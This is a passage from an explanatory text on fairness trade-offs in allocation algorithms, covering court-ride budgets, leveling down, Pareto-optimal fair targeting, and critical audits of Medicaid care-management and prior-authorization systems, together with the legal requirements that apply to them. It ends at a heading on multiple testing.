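Some designers go further than auditing rates and require a policy to treat groups equally often, or to spend equally on them. Simulations can estimate how much such a requirement reduces the policy's benefits, because researchers can run the same policy with and without it. One of the most detailed examples comes from a public defender's office, where the treatment is a free ride to court.

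### Free rides to court

In the United States, people who miss a court date can be arrested and jailed for weeks or months, and some miss it because they have no way to get there. In *Learning to Be Fair*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2024) asked how a public defender should divide a limited budget for rides. They used records of 65,193 court dates in Santa Clara County, California, from 2017 to 2023.

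From the records up to 2020, they built a model of each later client's chance of appearing without a ride. It used age, race, the severity of the charge, past appearances, the date and the distance from home to the courthouse. The ride program was hypothetical, so they assumed that every client who got a ride would appear, and that rides cost $5 per mile in each direction. They then ranked clients by

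ρ = (Y(1) − Y(0)) / c,

where Y(1) and Y(0) are the estimated chances of appearing with and without a ride, and c is the cost. A client with a 70 percent chance of appearing who lives 3 miles away scores 0.30/30, or 0.010 appearances per dollar. The same client living 6 miles away would score 0.005.

With $50,000 a year, the county would spend an average of $6.86 per White client and $4.54 per Vietnamese client if it gave rides in this order. Its Vietnamese residents tend to live farther from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. In an earlier version of the study, with 22,283 cases and a budget of $80,000, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021) found a similar gap, $7.40 compared with $5.38.

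The records show where clients live and how often they appeared without a ride, but they contain no evidence that rides help clients appear. A ride doesn't help someone who forgets the date or can't leave work. If rides helped distant clients more than nearby ones, the spending gap would be smaller than the study suggests.

### The cost of equal spending

To examine the trade-off, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues created a synthetic population of 5,000 Black and 5,000 White clients. Each client has a 75 percent chance of appearing without a ride and is certain to appear with one. The budget is again $50,000, and Black clients live farther from court on average. For each level of spending on Black clients, they calculated the largest possible number of additional appearances. Equal spending produced fewer additional appearances than the maximum, because the same money buys fewer long rides.

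In a simplified version with rounded numbers, a ride costs $10 for every White client and $20 for every Black client, and each ride adds a quarter of an appearance on average.

| Rule | Rides, White clients | Rides, Black clients | Added appearances, White | Added appearances, Black | Total added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most appearances | 5,000 | 0 | 1,250 | 0 | 1,250 |
| Equal spending | 2,500 | 1,250 | 625 | 313 | 938 |
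| Equal ride rates | 1,667 | 1,667 | 417 | 417 | 833 |

Equal spending still gives Black clients half as many rides as White clients. Equal ride rates are the closest counterpart to equal pruning rates, and they require spending twice as much on Black clients as on White clients. Both rules lower the total, but Black clients gain from each. The first row is more extreme than the published simulation, where costs vary within each group and the most efficient policy also gives rides to some Black clients.

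Chohlas-Wood and colleagues also looked at a policy that equalizes error rates, so that the same share of each group's potential beneficiaries goes without a ride. In their synthetic population, every client is equally likely to benefit, so equalizing error rates is the same as equalizing ride rates.

### A price on unequal spending

Instead of choosing one of these rules in advance, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues propose asking the people affected by a program, or responsible for it, how much inequality they would accept for better results. They express the answer as a utility function. In its simplest form, the utility of a policy π is

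U(π) = E[Y] − ∑ λ·|E[c | g] − E[c]|,

where the sum runs over the groups g. The first term is the share of clients who appear in court. The second is a parity penalty. For each group, it takes the difference between average spending on that group and average spending on everyone, then multiplies it by a weight λ. If λ is zero, only appearances count. If λ is very large, the best policy spends equally.

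The weight λ sets how many appearances it is worth losing to make spending more equal. At λ = 0.004, bringing one group's spending a dollar closer to the average justifies losing up to 4 appearances per 1,000 clients. In the simplified example, moving from the first row to the second closes a gap of $5 for each group and reduces appearances by about 31 per 1,000 clients, so the move is worthwhile if λ is above roughly 0.003.

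The function can also include other goals. An office could give more weight to clients who often encounter the police, since an open warrant is more likely to put them in jail. It could also penalize gaps in outcomes instead of gaps in spending, much as the Medicaid method with group-specific thresholds can cap harm instead of equalizing the number of available steps. A penalty on outcome gaps would be closer to what matters for a hospital that prunes treatments, but it requires estimates of treatment effects.

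Chohlas-Wood and colleagues tested the penalty in 2,000 simulated programs, each with 1,000 White and Vietnamese clients and an average budget of $5 per client. The system could offer a ride, a transit voucher or nothing, and learned what worked as the program went on. One learning method spent $3.36 less than average on each Vietnamese client without the penalty and $2.21 less with it. The penalty also reduced the shortfall by about a dollar for two other learning methods. The paper gives the penalty's weight as 0.0006 in one place and 0.004 in another, so it is unclear which value produced these reductions.

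### The survey

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues then surveyed 297 Americans, whom the survey company selected to resemble US adults in sex, age and ethnicity. Respondents read about the synthetic population and chose the way they would prefer to divide the budget from five options. One option produced the most appearances, and another spent equally on Black and White clients. Of the other three, one spent less on Black clients than the option with the most appearances did, and two spent more on Black clients than on White clients.

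The vast majority gave up some appearances so that the program would spend more on Black clients. On average, both Democrats and Republicans chose close to equal spending, but preferences varied widely within each party.

These answers count against pure efficiency, since most respondents accepted more people going to jail in return for more equal spending. But they don't establish support for strict parity. The average answer can be close to equal spending even if many respondents wanted something else. Respondents also saw only one set of trade-offs. Someone who would give up 50 appearances for equal spending might refuse to give up 500, whereas a strict parity rule requires equal spending however many appearances are lost.

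The survey measured public opinion about a hypothetical program, and the clients of a real one might answer differently. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues add that the law may forbid an office to allocate rides by race, so it might have to use something like geography instead. They also point out that judges could reduce jail time more simply by issuing fewer warrants for missed court dates.

### Leveling down

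In the court example, equal spending helps one group at the expense of the other. A parity rule can also leave both groups worse off. This is a form of philosophers' leveling-down objection, which holds that equality has little merit if it takes from some people and benefits nobody. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, a dissertation by Joachim Baumann, lists it among the criticisms of group fairness criteria.

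In Baumann's medical example, treatment raises a patient's utility by 0.4 if she has no side effects and lowers it by 0.4 if she does. If p is her chance of having none, her average gain is 0.4p − 0.4(1 − p), or 0.8p − 0.4. Suppose there are two groups, A and B, of 1,000 patients each, and side effects are more common in B.

| Chance of escaping side effects | Average gain from treatment | Patients in group A | Patients in group B |
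|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.32 | 300 | 100 |
| 60% | +0.08 | 300 | 100 |
| 40% | −0.08 | 400 | 800 |

The best policy for each group treats everyone who stands to gain, which is 60 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B. The next table compares it with three ways of making the rates equal. In all four, doctors treat the patients with the best chances first.

| Share treated | Total gain, group A | Total gain, group B | Gap |
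|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of A, 20% of B | 120 | 40 | 80 |
| 20% of both | 64 | 40 | 24 |
| 40% of both | 104 | 24 | 80 |
| 60% of both | 120 | 8 | 112 |

With both rates set at 40 percent, 200 patients in group A lose a treatment that would help them on average, and 200 in group B get one that would hurt them on average. Each group loses 16 units, so the gap between them stays the same. At 20 percent the gap narrows, but only because group A is worse off. At 60 percent only group B loses, and it was originally treated less often.

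All of this assumes that the hospital knows each patient's risk. If its model exaggerates the risk of side effects in group B, some of the additional patients would benefit, and equal rates could improve on the original policy. An auditor would therefore want to know how accurate the risk estimates are in each group before recommending either policy.

### Equal selection and equal outcomes

Equal treatment rates can also conflict with equal results. *Inherent Trade-offs in the Fair Allocation of Treatments* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2020) compares two rules. One gives similar people in each group the same chance of treatment, and the other limits the difference in average outcomes between groups.

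The paper first uses simulated data in which everyone has an outcome of 0 without treatment. Each person has a number x, and these numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Treatment adds x to the outcome in one group and 1.4x in the other, which the paper calls the protected group. The two groups are about the same size.

If people with the same x have the same chance of treatment, the protected group always gains 1.4 times as much as the other, so the average gain across both groups is three times the gap between them. Treating everyone produces an average gain of 0.6 and a gap of 0.2. Limiting the gap to 0.05 limits the average gain to 0.15, and eliminating the gap requires treating nobody.

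Unequal selection removes this conflict. If a policy treated everyone in the less responsive group and only those with x above about 0.53 in the protected group, both groups would gain 0.5 on average. In this simulation, unequal selection has to favor the less responsive group because the protected group responds better to treatment, although the paper describes unequal selection as affirmative action for the protected group.

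They also analyzed test scores in about 2,000 US counties. The treatment was above-median school funding, and the groups were counties with above-median and below-median shares of Black households. Counties with higher shares of Black households had lower scores to start with. When the budget was small and both groups had to have equal chances of extra funding, no policy could bring the score gap between them below a strict limit. Allowing unequal chances made it possible to meet stricter limits, and it raised average scores when the limit was tight. In one version, with extra funding for 40 percent of counties, allowing unequal chances shifted money toward Louisiana, Mississippi, Alabama and the Carolinas.

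The conflict in the simulated data follows from the formula that generated them. The school results depend on estimates from existing records and on the assumption that counties with similar recorded characteristics didn't differ in other ways that affected both funding and scores.

### Fairness among Pareto-optimal policies

Leveling down is possible because most fairness measures compare groups without considering how well either one does. If the measure is the gap in average gains, a policy that treats nobody gets a perfect score. In *Fair Policy Targeting*, Viviano and Bradic (2020) rule out such policies by first limiting the choice to Pareto-optimal ones, for which no available alternative would improve one group's average outcome without lowering the other's. They then choose the least unfair of these, using whatever measure of unfairness the policymaker prefers.

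Suppose a hospital has 1,800 treatment places for two groups of 1,000 patients each. Treatment produces 20 additional good outcomes per 100 patients treated in group A and 10 per 100 in group B. The hospital could equalize the gains at 100 additional good outcomes per group by treating all of group B and 500 patients in group A, but 300 places would go unused. Viviano and Bradic's method would give those places to patients in group A, raising that group's gain to 160. The gap between the groups would then be 60, but group B would be no worse off.

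The method finds the best policies under many weightings of the two groups' welfare, then selects the least unfair one, so the policymaker doesn't have to decide in advance how much each group's welfare should count. Legal restrictions, such as a ban on using sex to assign treatment, can limit which policies are available.

Viviano and Bradic applied it to 335 finalists for a North American entrepreneurship program for students, of whom 26 percent were women. The outcome was whether a student worked in a startup after the program. They compared policies that could offer at most 150 places, and estimated the share of women and the share of men who would work in a startup under each policy.

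| Policy | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average outcome, may use sex | 37.6% | 27.2% |
| Highest average outcome, may not use sex | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| As above, and women must gain at least as much as men | 33.1% | 26.5% |
| Pareto optimal, with the smallest gap in selection rates | 43.3% | 20.8% |

The policy in the third row has a constraint intended to protect women, but both women and men do worse under it than under the first policy. Banning the use of sex also contributed, lowering the women's figure by 8.8 points, of which adding the constraint recovered 4.3. In a second version with different information about the applicants, the constrained policy was worse for women but slightly better for men. The sample included only about 87 women, and the published comparison has no margins of error, so it is weak evidence about how often fairness constraints hurt everyone.

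Viviano and Bradic present their approach as an application of the medical principle "first do no harm". The approach avoids wasting benefits, but it doesn't protect each group from loss. The men's figure is 6.4 points lower under the last policy in the table than under the first. A hospital that wanted pruning to leave no group worse off than under current care would have to add that as a separate condition. It would also need reliable estimates of treatment effects in each group, which hospital records often can't provide.

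### Reanalyses of the opioid trial

A policy that ignores patients' condition can get a perfect fairness score. Two reanalyses of the same 207 patients from PowerED, the opioid trial described earlier, included such a policy, which chose at random among the trial's three types of call. Wang and colleagues published the first in January 2025, and *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* followed in August 2026.

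Both measured unfairness as the share of decisions that would change if the patient had belonged to another group, and a policy's value as its total reward over time. Each week's reward was 7 minus the patient's self-reported opioid risk score. The results for ethnicity were as follows.

| Policy | Unfairness, 2025 | Value, 2025 | Unfairness, 2026 | Value, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses ethnicity | 0.39 | 56.87 | 0.46 | 57.26 |
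| Ignores ethnicity | 0.21 | 57.00 | 0.17 | 57.36 |
| Each paper's own fairness method | 0.16 | 56.93 | 0.10 | 57.26 |
| Random choice | 0.00 | 56.54 | 0.00 | 56.92 |

The random policy's perfect score follows from the definition, since nothing about a patient can affect a random choice. Its lower value is an empirical estimate and is much less certain. Random choice had the lowest value in both analyses for all four attributes tested (ethnicity, sex, age and education). But for ethnicity, its value was less than 1 percent below the best policy's. In the 2026 analysis, that difference was smaller than the typical variation between repeated runs. The two analyses also don't independently confirm each other, because they use the same patients.

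The patient data don't clearly show that fairness lowers a policy's value either. In both analyses, the policy that ignored ethnicity had a slightly higher value than the one that used it. Additional information can't make the best possible policy worse, so the difference probably reflects errors in learning or evaluating the policies. The trade-off is clearer in the papers' simulations, where the researchers controlled how group membership affected patients and fairer policies generally had lower values.

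The other fairness scores depend on a model of what each patient would have reported as a member of another group. The 2026 paper used estimates from its own method to score all the policies, which may have favored that method. It also scored Wang and colleagues' method at 0.18 for ethnicity, slightly worse than ignoring ethnicity, whereas Wang and colleagues had found their method fairer.

Wang and colleagues also found that the policy using all the information tended to give more treatment to patients who were younger, more educated, non-Hispanic or male, and that their method reduced this tendency. This comparison covers treatment, but the value in each analysis is an average over all patients, so it can't show whether opioid risk rose in one group while it fell in another.

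## Audits of care management and insurance systems

Care-management programs and health insurers already use algorithms to decide whom staff should contact first and which requests need closer review. Of the several published audits of these systems, most come from the companies that built them, and some tested them only on old records.

### HACO's risk threshold

Waymark is a US company that provides care management to people on Medicaid. Its staff phone, text or visit patients, book appointments, help with applications for benefits and arrange specialized services. Basu and colleagues, all at Waymark, developed HACO, the method described earlier that withholds care-coordination steps above a risk threshold. They tested it on the company's records of 2.77 million decisions about 168,126 patients, not on patients in care.

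HACO begins with a model that predicts the chance of an adverse event, meaning an emergency visit or hospital admission soon after a decision. The main inputs are the time step and the previous reward, which is negative after an adverse event. Using a separate set of decisions, Basu and colleagues set the threshold at a predicted risk of 3.8 percent so that about 90 percent of the predictions fell below it. HACO sets aside every step at or above that threshold and learns from the remaining steps which of nine actions to recommend.

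This way of choosing a threshold comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that use held-out cases to control how often a statement about new cases is wrong. In HACO, it controls the share of steps set aside but does not limit harm, although the paper calls the 10 percent setting a target risk level.

HACO kept 87.9 percent of steps. The rate of adverse events was 1.82 percent across all steps and 1.15 percent among those kept. For every 10,000 steps, these figures imply about 182 adverse events, with about 101 among the 8,790 steps kept and about 81 among the 1,210 pruned.

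| | Steps | Steps followed by an adverse event | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 8,790 | 101 | 1.15% |
| Set aside | 1,210 | 81 | 6.7% |
| All | 10,000 | 182 | 1.82% |

Basu and colleagues present the difference as a 37 percent reduction in harm. But their risk model uses only the patient's situation, so all nine actions have the same predicted risk. The rate is lower among the kept steps because HACO removed the steps of patients who were already at high risk, not because it chose safer actions.

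Setting those 1,210 steps aside would not have prevented the 81 events. It could cause more, because a patient who has just been in the hospital is likely to exceed the threshold and may badly need a call. The method also learns nothing from the steps above the threshold, so its recommendations are least supported for the patients at highest risk.

Basu and colleagues compared demographic groups by average total reward, which is lower when patients have more adverse events. Black patients had the best average (−0.150), followed by white patients (−0.177), Asian patients (−0.199), Hispanic patients (−0.206) and patients classed as "other" (−0.218). Women did slightly better than men, although the analysis counted patients of unknown sex as men. Differences by age were not significant.

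These averages describe the care that coordinators chose, before anyone applied the threshold. The published tables give neither the share of each group's steps that HACO set aside (its pruning rate) nor an estimate of the harm from pruning. The counts for the racial groups add up to about 266,000, but the dataset has only 168,126 patients, so some patients may appear more than once.

### FG-FARL's thresholds for each group

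A single threshold removes more steps from a group with more high-risk patients. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2025) therefore gave each group its own threshold in *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Population Health Management*. They tested this method, FG-FARL, on Waymark's old records as well.

The operator chooses what FG-FARL equalizes. In coverage mode, it sets each group's threshold so that about 90 percent of the group's steps fall below it, which amounts to demographic parity in pruning. In harm mode, it sets each threshold as high as possible while keeping the rate of adverse events among the group's remaining steps under a cap.

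The choice matters if one group is at higher risk. Suppose group A has 900 steps with a 1 percent risk of an adverse event and 100 with a 7 percent risk. Group B has 800 steps at 1 percent, 100 at 5 percent and 100 at 7 percent.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage mode: steps kept | 90% | 90% |
| Coverage mode: adverse events among kept steps | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Harm mode with a 1% cap: steps kept | 90% | 80% |
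| Harm mode with a 1% cap: adverse events among kept steps | 1.0% | 1.0% |

Waymark's records showed little of this conflict. The ranges below run from the lowest group to the highest.

| Mode and attribute | Steps kept | Adverse events among kept steps |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage mode, race | 87.5–88.1% | 1.1–1.2% |
| Harm mode, race | 99.6–99.7% | 1.6–1.8% |
| Coverage mode, sex | 87.8% | 1.1–1.2% |
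| Harm mode, sex | 99.6–99.7% | 1.7% |

Equalizing coverage also left harm rates nearly equal. Harm mode kept almost every step, so it lost most of the reduction in recorded harm. For race, the gap in harm rates was slightly wider in harm mode than in coverage mode.

Harm mode removed so little because the cap was loose. Basu and colleagues set it at about 3.1 percent, which was the harm rate under a single threshold (about 1.1 percent) plus a tolerance of 2 percentage points. This was well above the overall rate of 1.8 percent. The harm-mode results for race stayed the same when they changed the setting behind the single threshold from 5 to 10 to 20 percent. The experiment is poor evidence of how a strict cap would affect coverage.

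FG-FARL applies the general threshold to any group with fewer than 200 cases in the data used to set thresholds, because a group-specific threshold estimated from so few cases would be unstable. These small groups may also be the ones for which the general threshold is most likely to be wrong.

Basu and colleagues also estimated the value of each policy with fitted Q-evaluation. FG-FARL, HACO and a policy that imitated the coordinators all scored −0.1659 to four decimal places. They warn against overinterpreting this because adverse events are rare and the evaluation model is simple. The interval for Black patients (−0.153 to −0.095) lies entirely above the one for patients classed as "other" (−0.235 to −0.180), although they describe the estimates for racial groups as overlapping.

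Both modes have a more basic limitation as fairness measures because they count adverse events only among the steps that remain. An auditor using them would miss a group whose members did badly after the algorithm set their steps aside. The algorithm can defer contact when it finds no safe action, but waiting may be the most dangerous option for a high-risk patient.

### The SARSA study

In *Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Acute Care Events Among Medicaid Populations*, Basu (2025) and five other Waymark employees estimated how patients would fare under a learned policy. The policy recommends one of nine options, including mental health support, food assistance and waiting. It uses SARSA (state, action, reward, state, action), an algorithm that learns the value of an action from what staff went on to do next, which should keep its recommendations close to existing practice. A filter removes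 services judged inappropriate for the patient, which is a form of action pruning.

The study used records of 3,175 Medicaid patients in Virginia and Washington State from 2023 and 2024. The team trained a neural network to predict how a patient's condition would change after each service, then simulated patients' futures under the SARSA policy, which no patient actually received care under. In the simulation, 46 percent of patients had an emergency visit or hospital stay, compared with 58 percent under usual care. The 95 percent interval for the difference ran from 2.2 to 21.8 percentage points.

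The gap between racial and ethnic groups fell from 8.9 to 5.6 percentage points, and the gap by gender fell from 5.3 to 3.8. It is unclear what these gaps measure, because the abstract describes them as differences in the rate of acute events, while the methods section defines them as the largest difference between groups in true positive or false positive rates. The paper also doesn't explain what would count as a false positive when a policy recommends services. The methods section treats a gap of up to 5 points as acceptable, so the racial and ethnic gap was still too large by that standard.

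The group comparisons also rest on very few people. The test set had 318 patients. If these patients resembled the full sample, about 42 were white, 38 Black, 16 Hispanic and 3 Asian, and most of the rest belonged to a category for other or multiple races.

SARSA would also have changed which services patients received.

| Service | Share of usual care | Share of SARSA's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
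| Chronic condition management | 36% | 54% |
| Substance use support | Under 0.1% | 26% |
| Mental health support | 34% | 4% |
| Housing assistance | 10% | 3% |
| Food assistance | 9% | 1% |

The paper doesn't break down these changes by demographic group, although an auditor could have done so without simulation. Such a breakdown would show who loses mental health support, which matters because 38 percent of the patients had depression. The reward depends mainly on acute visits and predicted risk, so worsening depression that affected neither would not count against the policy.

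Based on a review of 200 charts in which SARSA and the staff had disagreed, Basu and co-authors argue that the policy often identified substance use behind symptoms of anxiety or depression. They also credit SARSA with recommending food support to patients who had both chronic disease and too little food. That is hard to reconcile with the table, in which food assistance almost disappears.

### Outreach by risk or by expected benefit

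Waymark has also studied a system in live use. Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, compared two ways of ranking patients for outreach at Providence health system clinics in Washington State. Risk-based ranking prioritizes patients who are likely to need emergency or hospital care, while benefit-based ranking prioritizes those for whom care management is likely to reduce such visits. Benefit-based ranking therefore resembles the rule that Plecko and Bareinboim recommend for scarce treatments.

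Ranking patients by cost and ranking them by benefit can give very different results. A patient on a ventilator will have high costs but can't yet gain much from a care coordinator, while someone who has just started insulin might avoid a crisis with a little help. When the researchers applied both rankings to the same patients, the top thirds had only 20.4 percent of patients in common. Doctors who reviewed the rankings found that the benefit-based one favored patients with newer diagnoses, fewer other illnesses and more trouble with insurance or medication.

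The study followed 9,266 patients, all from the 30 percent with the highest predicted risk. From May to August 2024, every clinic used risk-based ranking. In September, clinics serving 4,694 of the patients switched to benefit-based ranking, while clinics serving the other 4,572 kept risk-based ranking. Providence and Waymark chose which clinics would switch, partly based on the clinics' readiness, so this was not a randomized trial. The outreach staff didn't know which ranking had produced their lists.

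Sheth and colleagues used a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares the change over time in one set of clinics with the change in the other, so that any stable difference between them cancels out. They also matched patients on characteristics such as age, race, illness and earlier acute visits. After the switch, patients at the benefit-based clinics had 92.4 fewer acute visits per 1,000 member-months than the 187.5 expected without it (95 percent interval, 72 to 113 fewer). A member-month is one person enrolled for one month.

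| Group | Fewer acute visits per 1,000 member-months | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 64.7 | 15–114 |
| Hispanic patients | 82.4 | 47–118 |
| White patients | 106.1 | 74–138 |

This is close to the comparison the equal benefit criterion requires. All three groups appear to have gained. Sheth and colleagues describe the gains as similar, but the estimate is 41 visits larger for white patients than for Black patients. If the two estimates are independent, the data are compatible with both equal gains and a gap of about 100 visits.

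The overall reduction of 92 visits per 1,000 member-months is surprisingly large. Staff engaged only 2,845 of the 9,266 patients (31 percent), at similar rates in both sets of clinics. Among engaged patients, the estimated reduction was 208.4 visits per 1,000 member-months, which is about 64 when averaged over all patients. The remaining 28 or so would have to come from patients whom staff never engaged, from chance, or from something else that changed at the clinics.

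Sheth and colleagues calculated that an unmeasured variable could explain the result if it were associated with both the choice of clinics and acute visits by a factor of at least 1.5. They consider an association of that size substantial, but a change in staffing or access at a few clinics might be enough. They found no similar change among lower-risk patients, who were not eligible for outreach, which supports their result.

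Waymark also had a financial interest in the result. All the authors except Anders were employees with stock options, and health plans pay the company out of the savings from fewer emergency visits and hospital stays.

The design can't detect unfairness in the selection of the 9,266 patients. If members of a group go to the hospital less often than others who are equally sick, a model that predicts acute visits will leave more of them out of the top 30 percent. Neither ranking would include the patients left out, so they would not appear in the subgroup results.

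### Anterior's audit of prior authorization

In prior authorization, an insurer checks that a requested treatment meets its rules before agreeing to pay. Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026), in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, audited a system that their own company, Anterior, had already deployed. The system uses large language models to compare a patient's records with the insurer's guideline, then recommends either approving the request or escalating it to a human reviewer. It never recommends denial, but a needless escalation can still delay care.

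Selvaraj and colleagues compared the system's recommendations with the decisions of registered nurses who worked from the same documents. The audit covered 7,166 cases under 27 guidelines and counted every disagreement as an error. They chose not to compare approval rates because guidelines can set different criteria by age or sex, and some diseases are more common in some groups, so equal approval rates could require decisions that contradict the guidelines.

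| Attribute | Cases | Error rates | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 6,505 | Women 5.8%, men 6.3% | −0.5 (−1.7 to 0.7) |
| Age | 6,786 | 22–50 years 5.8%, 51 and over 6.3% | −0.5 (−1.7 to 0.7) |
| Race | 920 | Non-white 6.7%, white 7.3% | −0.6 (−4.8 to 3.7) |
| Insurance type | 1,929 | Medicaid or marketplace 5.9%, commercial or employer 5.7% | +0.1 (−2.6 to 2.8) |

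Selvaraj and colleagues conclude that there is no meaningful disparity by sex, age or insurance type, which they used as a stand-in for income. They decided in advance to treat gaps of less than 5 percentage points as unimportant, a generous margin when the overall error rate is only 6 percent. They call the result for race inconclusive because the interval extended beyond 5 points after they adjusted for the guideline and other characteristics.

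Race was missing from the records in 87 percent of cases. Only 164 patients were recorded as non-white, and the system made about 11 errors in their cases. One more error would have raised the group's error rate by 0.6 points, as much as the observed gap. The category also combines all non-white patients, so the average could hide a high error rate in one group.

Counting every disagreement as an error hides an important difference between the two kinds.

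| | Nurse approved | Nurse escalated |
|---|---|---|
| System recommended approval | 2,901 | 230 |
| System recommended escalation | 203 | 3,832 |

If the nurses were right, the 203 patients in the lower left faced a needless delay, while the 230 in the upper right may have had treatment approved too readily. The paper doesn't report these errors by demographic group. If the system wrongly approved 60 of every 1,000 requests in one group and needlessly escalated 60 of every 1,000 in another, the error rates would be equal, but only the second group would wait longer.

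A better measure of access would be the share of approvable requests that the system escalated. Across all patients, this was 203 out of 3,104, or 6.5 percent. Requiring this share to be the same in every group would be a form of equal opportunity.

### Biased reviewers

The audit treats the nurses' decisions as correct. Suppose each of two groups makes 1,000 requests, of which 500 meet the guideline. The nurses approve all 500 in group A, but in group B they approve only 450 and needlessly escalate the other 50. The next table shows how the audit would rate two systems.

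| | Error rate, group A | Error rate, group B | Valid requests escalated in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| System that copies the nurses | 0% | 0% | 50 |
| System that follows the guideline correctly | 0% | 5% | 0 |

The audit would find no disparity in the system that reproduces the nurses' bias and a 5-point disparity in the one that corrects it. Bovenzi and colleagues' consensus-based method has the same weakness.

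Selvaraj and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers may be biased. An auditor could test for this by having several reviewers independently judge a sample of cases with the patient's race removed. The reviewers should not see the system's recommendation either, since they may defer to it. Selvaraj and colleagues don't report whether Anterior's nurses could see it.

Reviewers who apply a guideline perfectly can still reproduce unfairness in the guideline. If an insurer has stricter rules for a disease that is more common in one group, comparing patients under the same guideline won't reveal that unfairness. The audit also didn't follow patients to see whether delays affected their health.

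### Cost as a stand-in for health

Outside researchers conducted the best-known audit in care management. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that affected millions of people and that health systems were using to choose patients for extra help. It found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

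The algorithm predicted health-care costs, which its users treated as a measure of need. Black patients have less access to care, so less money is spent on them than on equally sick white patients. A model that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate Black patients' needs. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting this would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

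The researchers took their results to the manufacturer. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the company confirmed the bias using data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version of the algorithm that combined predicted costs with predicted health.

An audit could have used outcome data and still missed the bias. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* that the scores predicted costs about equally well for both groups. The auditors found the bias only when they compared the scores with illness.

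Waymark's studies measure harm by emergency visits and hospital stays, and this measure may have a similar weakness. Black patients had the best average reward in the HACO study, meaning their records showed fewer or less costly adverse events. They may have been healthier, or they may have been less likely to go to the hospital when sick.

### The 2026 reanalysis

In November 2026, Modenesi and colleagues used the cost-based algorithm to test a method for finding where a model makes errors and whom they affect. They used public synthetic data that Obermeyer's team had generated from the original records. The data cover 48,784 patient-years, 11 percent of them for Black patients. To compare the algorithm's scores with health, Modenesi and colleagues converted each score into a predicted number of chronic conditions.

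The method sorts patients into pockets, the paper's term for groups whose recorded characteristics predict illness in similar ways. It trains many decision trees to predict the number of conditions a patient has, and treats two patients as similar if the trees often place them in the same final category. It then looks for clusters of similar patients, without using race or sex. The method measures errors on a separate sample, so it doesn't test a pocket on the same data that suggested it.

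For each pocket c, the method estimates two quantities:

μ = E[f − Y | c]

δ = E[f − Y | c, Black] − E[f − Y | c, white],

where f is the predicted number of conditions and Y the actual number. A negative μ means that the model underestimates illness in the pocket. A negative δ means that it underestimates illness more for Black patients than for white patients in the same pocket.

The score's average prediction was wrong in all five pockets, but the errors canceled out, so its overall average of 1.35 conditions was close to the actual average of 1.36. In the sickest pocket, which contained a third of the patient-years and mostly people with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, the score predicted 0.78 too few conditions. In the other four, it predicted between 0.19 and 0.72 too many. A second way of grouping patients isolated the sickest 3 percent, for whom the score predicted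 an average of 4.3 conditions and the actual average was 7.7.

The score underestimated illness by 0.65 more conditions for Black patients than for white patients. Part of this gap arose because the sickest pocket, where the score underestimated illness for both groups, contained 49 percent of Black patient-years but only 33 percent of white patient-years. The rest came from differences within pockets. In the sickest pocket, the score underestimated illness by 0.61 more conditions for Black patients than for white patients.

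By a rough calculation from these figures, about 0.2 of the 0.65 gap comes from the concentration of Black patients in the sickest pocket, and the rest comes from gaps within pockets. Raising the predictions for everyone in the sickest pocket would reduce the part due to concentration, but Black patients there would still score lower than equally sick white patients.

Modenesi and colleagues also trained two new models that differed only in that one predicted cost and the other predicted the number of conditions. Predicting conditions instead of cost reduced the Black–white gap by 0.47 conditions. An overall gap of 0.13 remained, but the method detected no gap within any pocket. The change also removed a gap by sex, which an audit of race alone would have missed. The cost model had overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's.

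The results come from synthetic data, and no hospital used the score to predict the number of conditions. That number is also an imperfect measure of health, because the records leave out undiagnosed conditions. If Black patients with less access to care have more undiagnosed illness, even a model that predicts recorded conditions perfectly will underestimate their needs.

### Legal requirements

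Neither US health nondiscrimination rules nor the EU's AI Act requires equal rates or equal outcomes. In the US, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programs, and a 2024 rule applies it to tools that support decisions about patient care, including insurers' utilization management software. According to the law firm Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*, organizations must make reasonable efforts to identify risky tools. The rule directs those efforts at tools that use inputs such as race, sex or age, so an organization could overlook a cost-based score that doesn't use race. A court struck down the rule's gender-identity provisions, but the others remained in force as of a June 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026). On July 23, 2026, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026)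 announced that it was ending disparate-impact liability under its regulations for Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, color and national origin. Those regulations had prohibited discriminatory effects as well as intentional discrimination, as LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* explains. A racial gap in rates or outcomes is therefore no longer enough to violate them, though it might still be evidence of intent. The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could endanger health or lead to unlawful discrimination, but it doesn't specify a fairness measure. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

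## Testing several demographic attributes: choosing and correcting the tests

Most audits run more than one hypothesis test. Each test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the groups do not differ, and the auditor reports a difference if the p-value is below a threshold such as 0.05. At that threshold, a test produces a false alarm 5 percent of the time when the null hypothesis is true, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows with every test.

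### How the tests multiply

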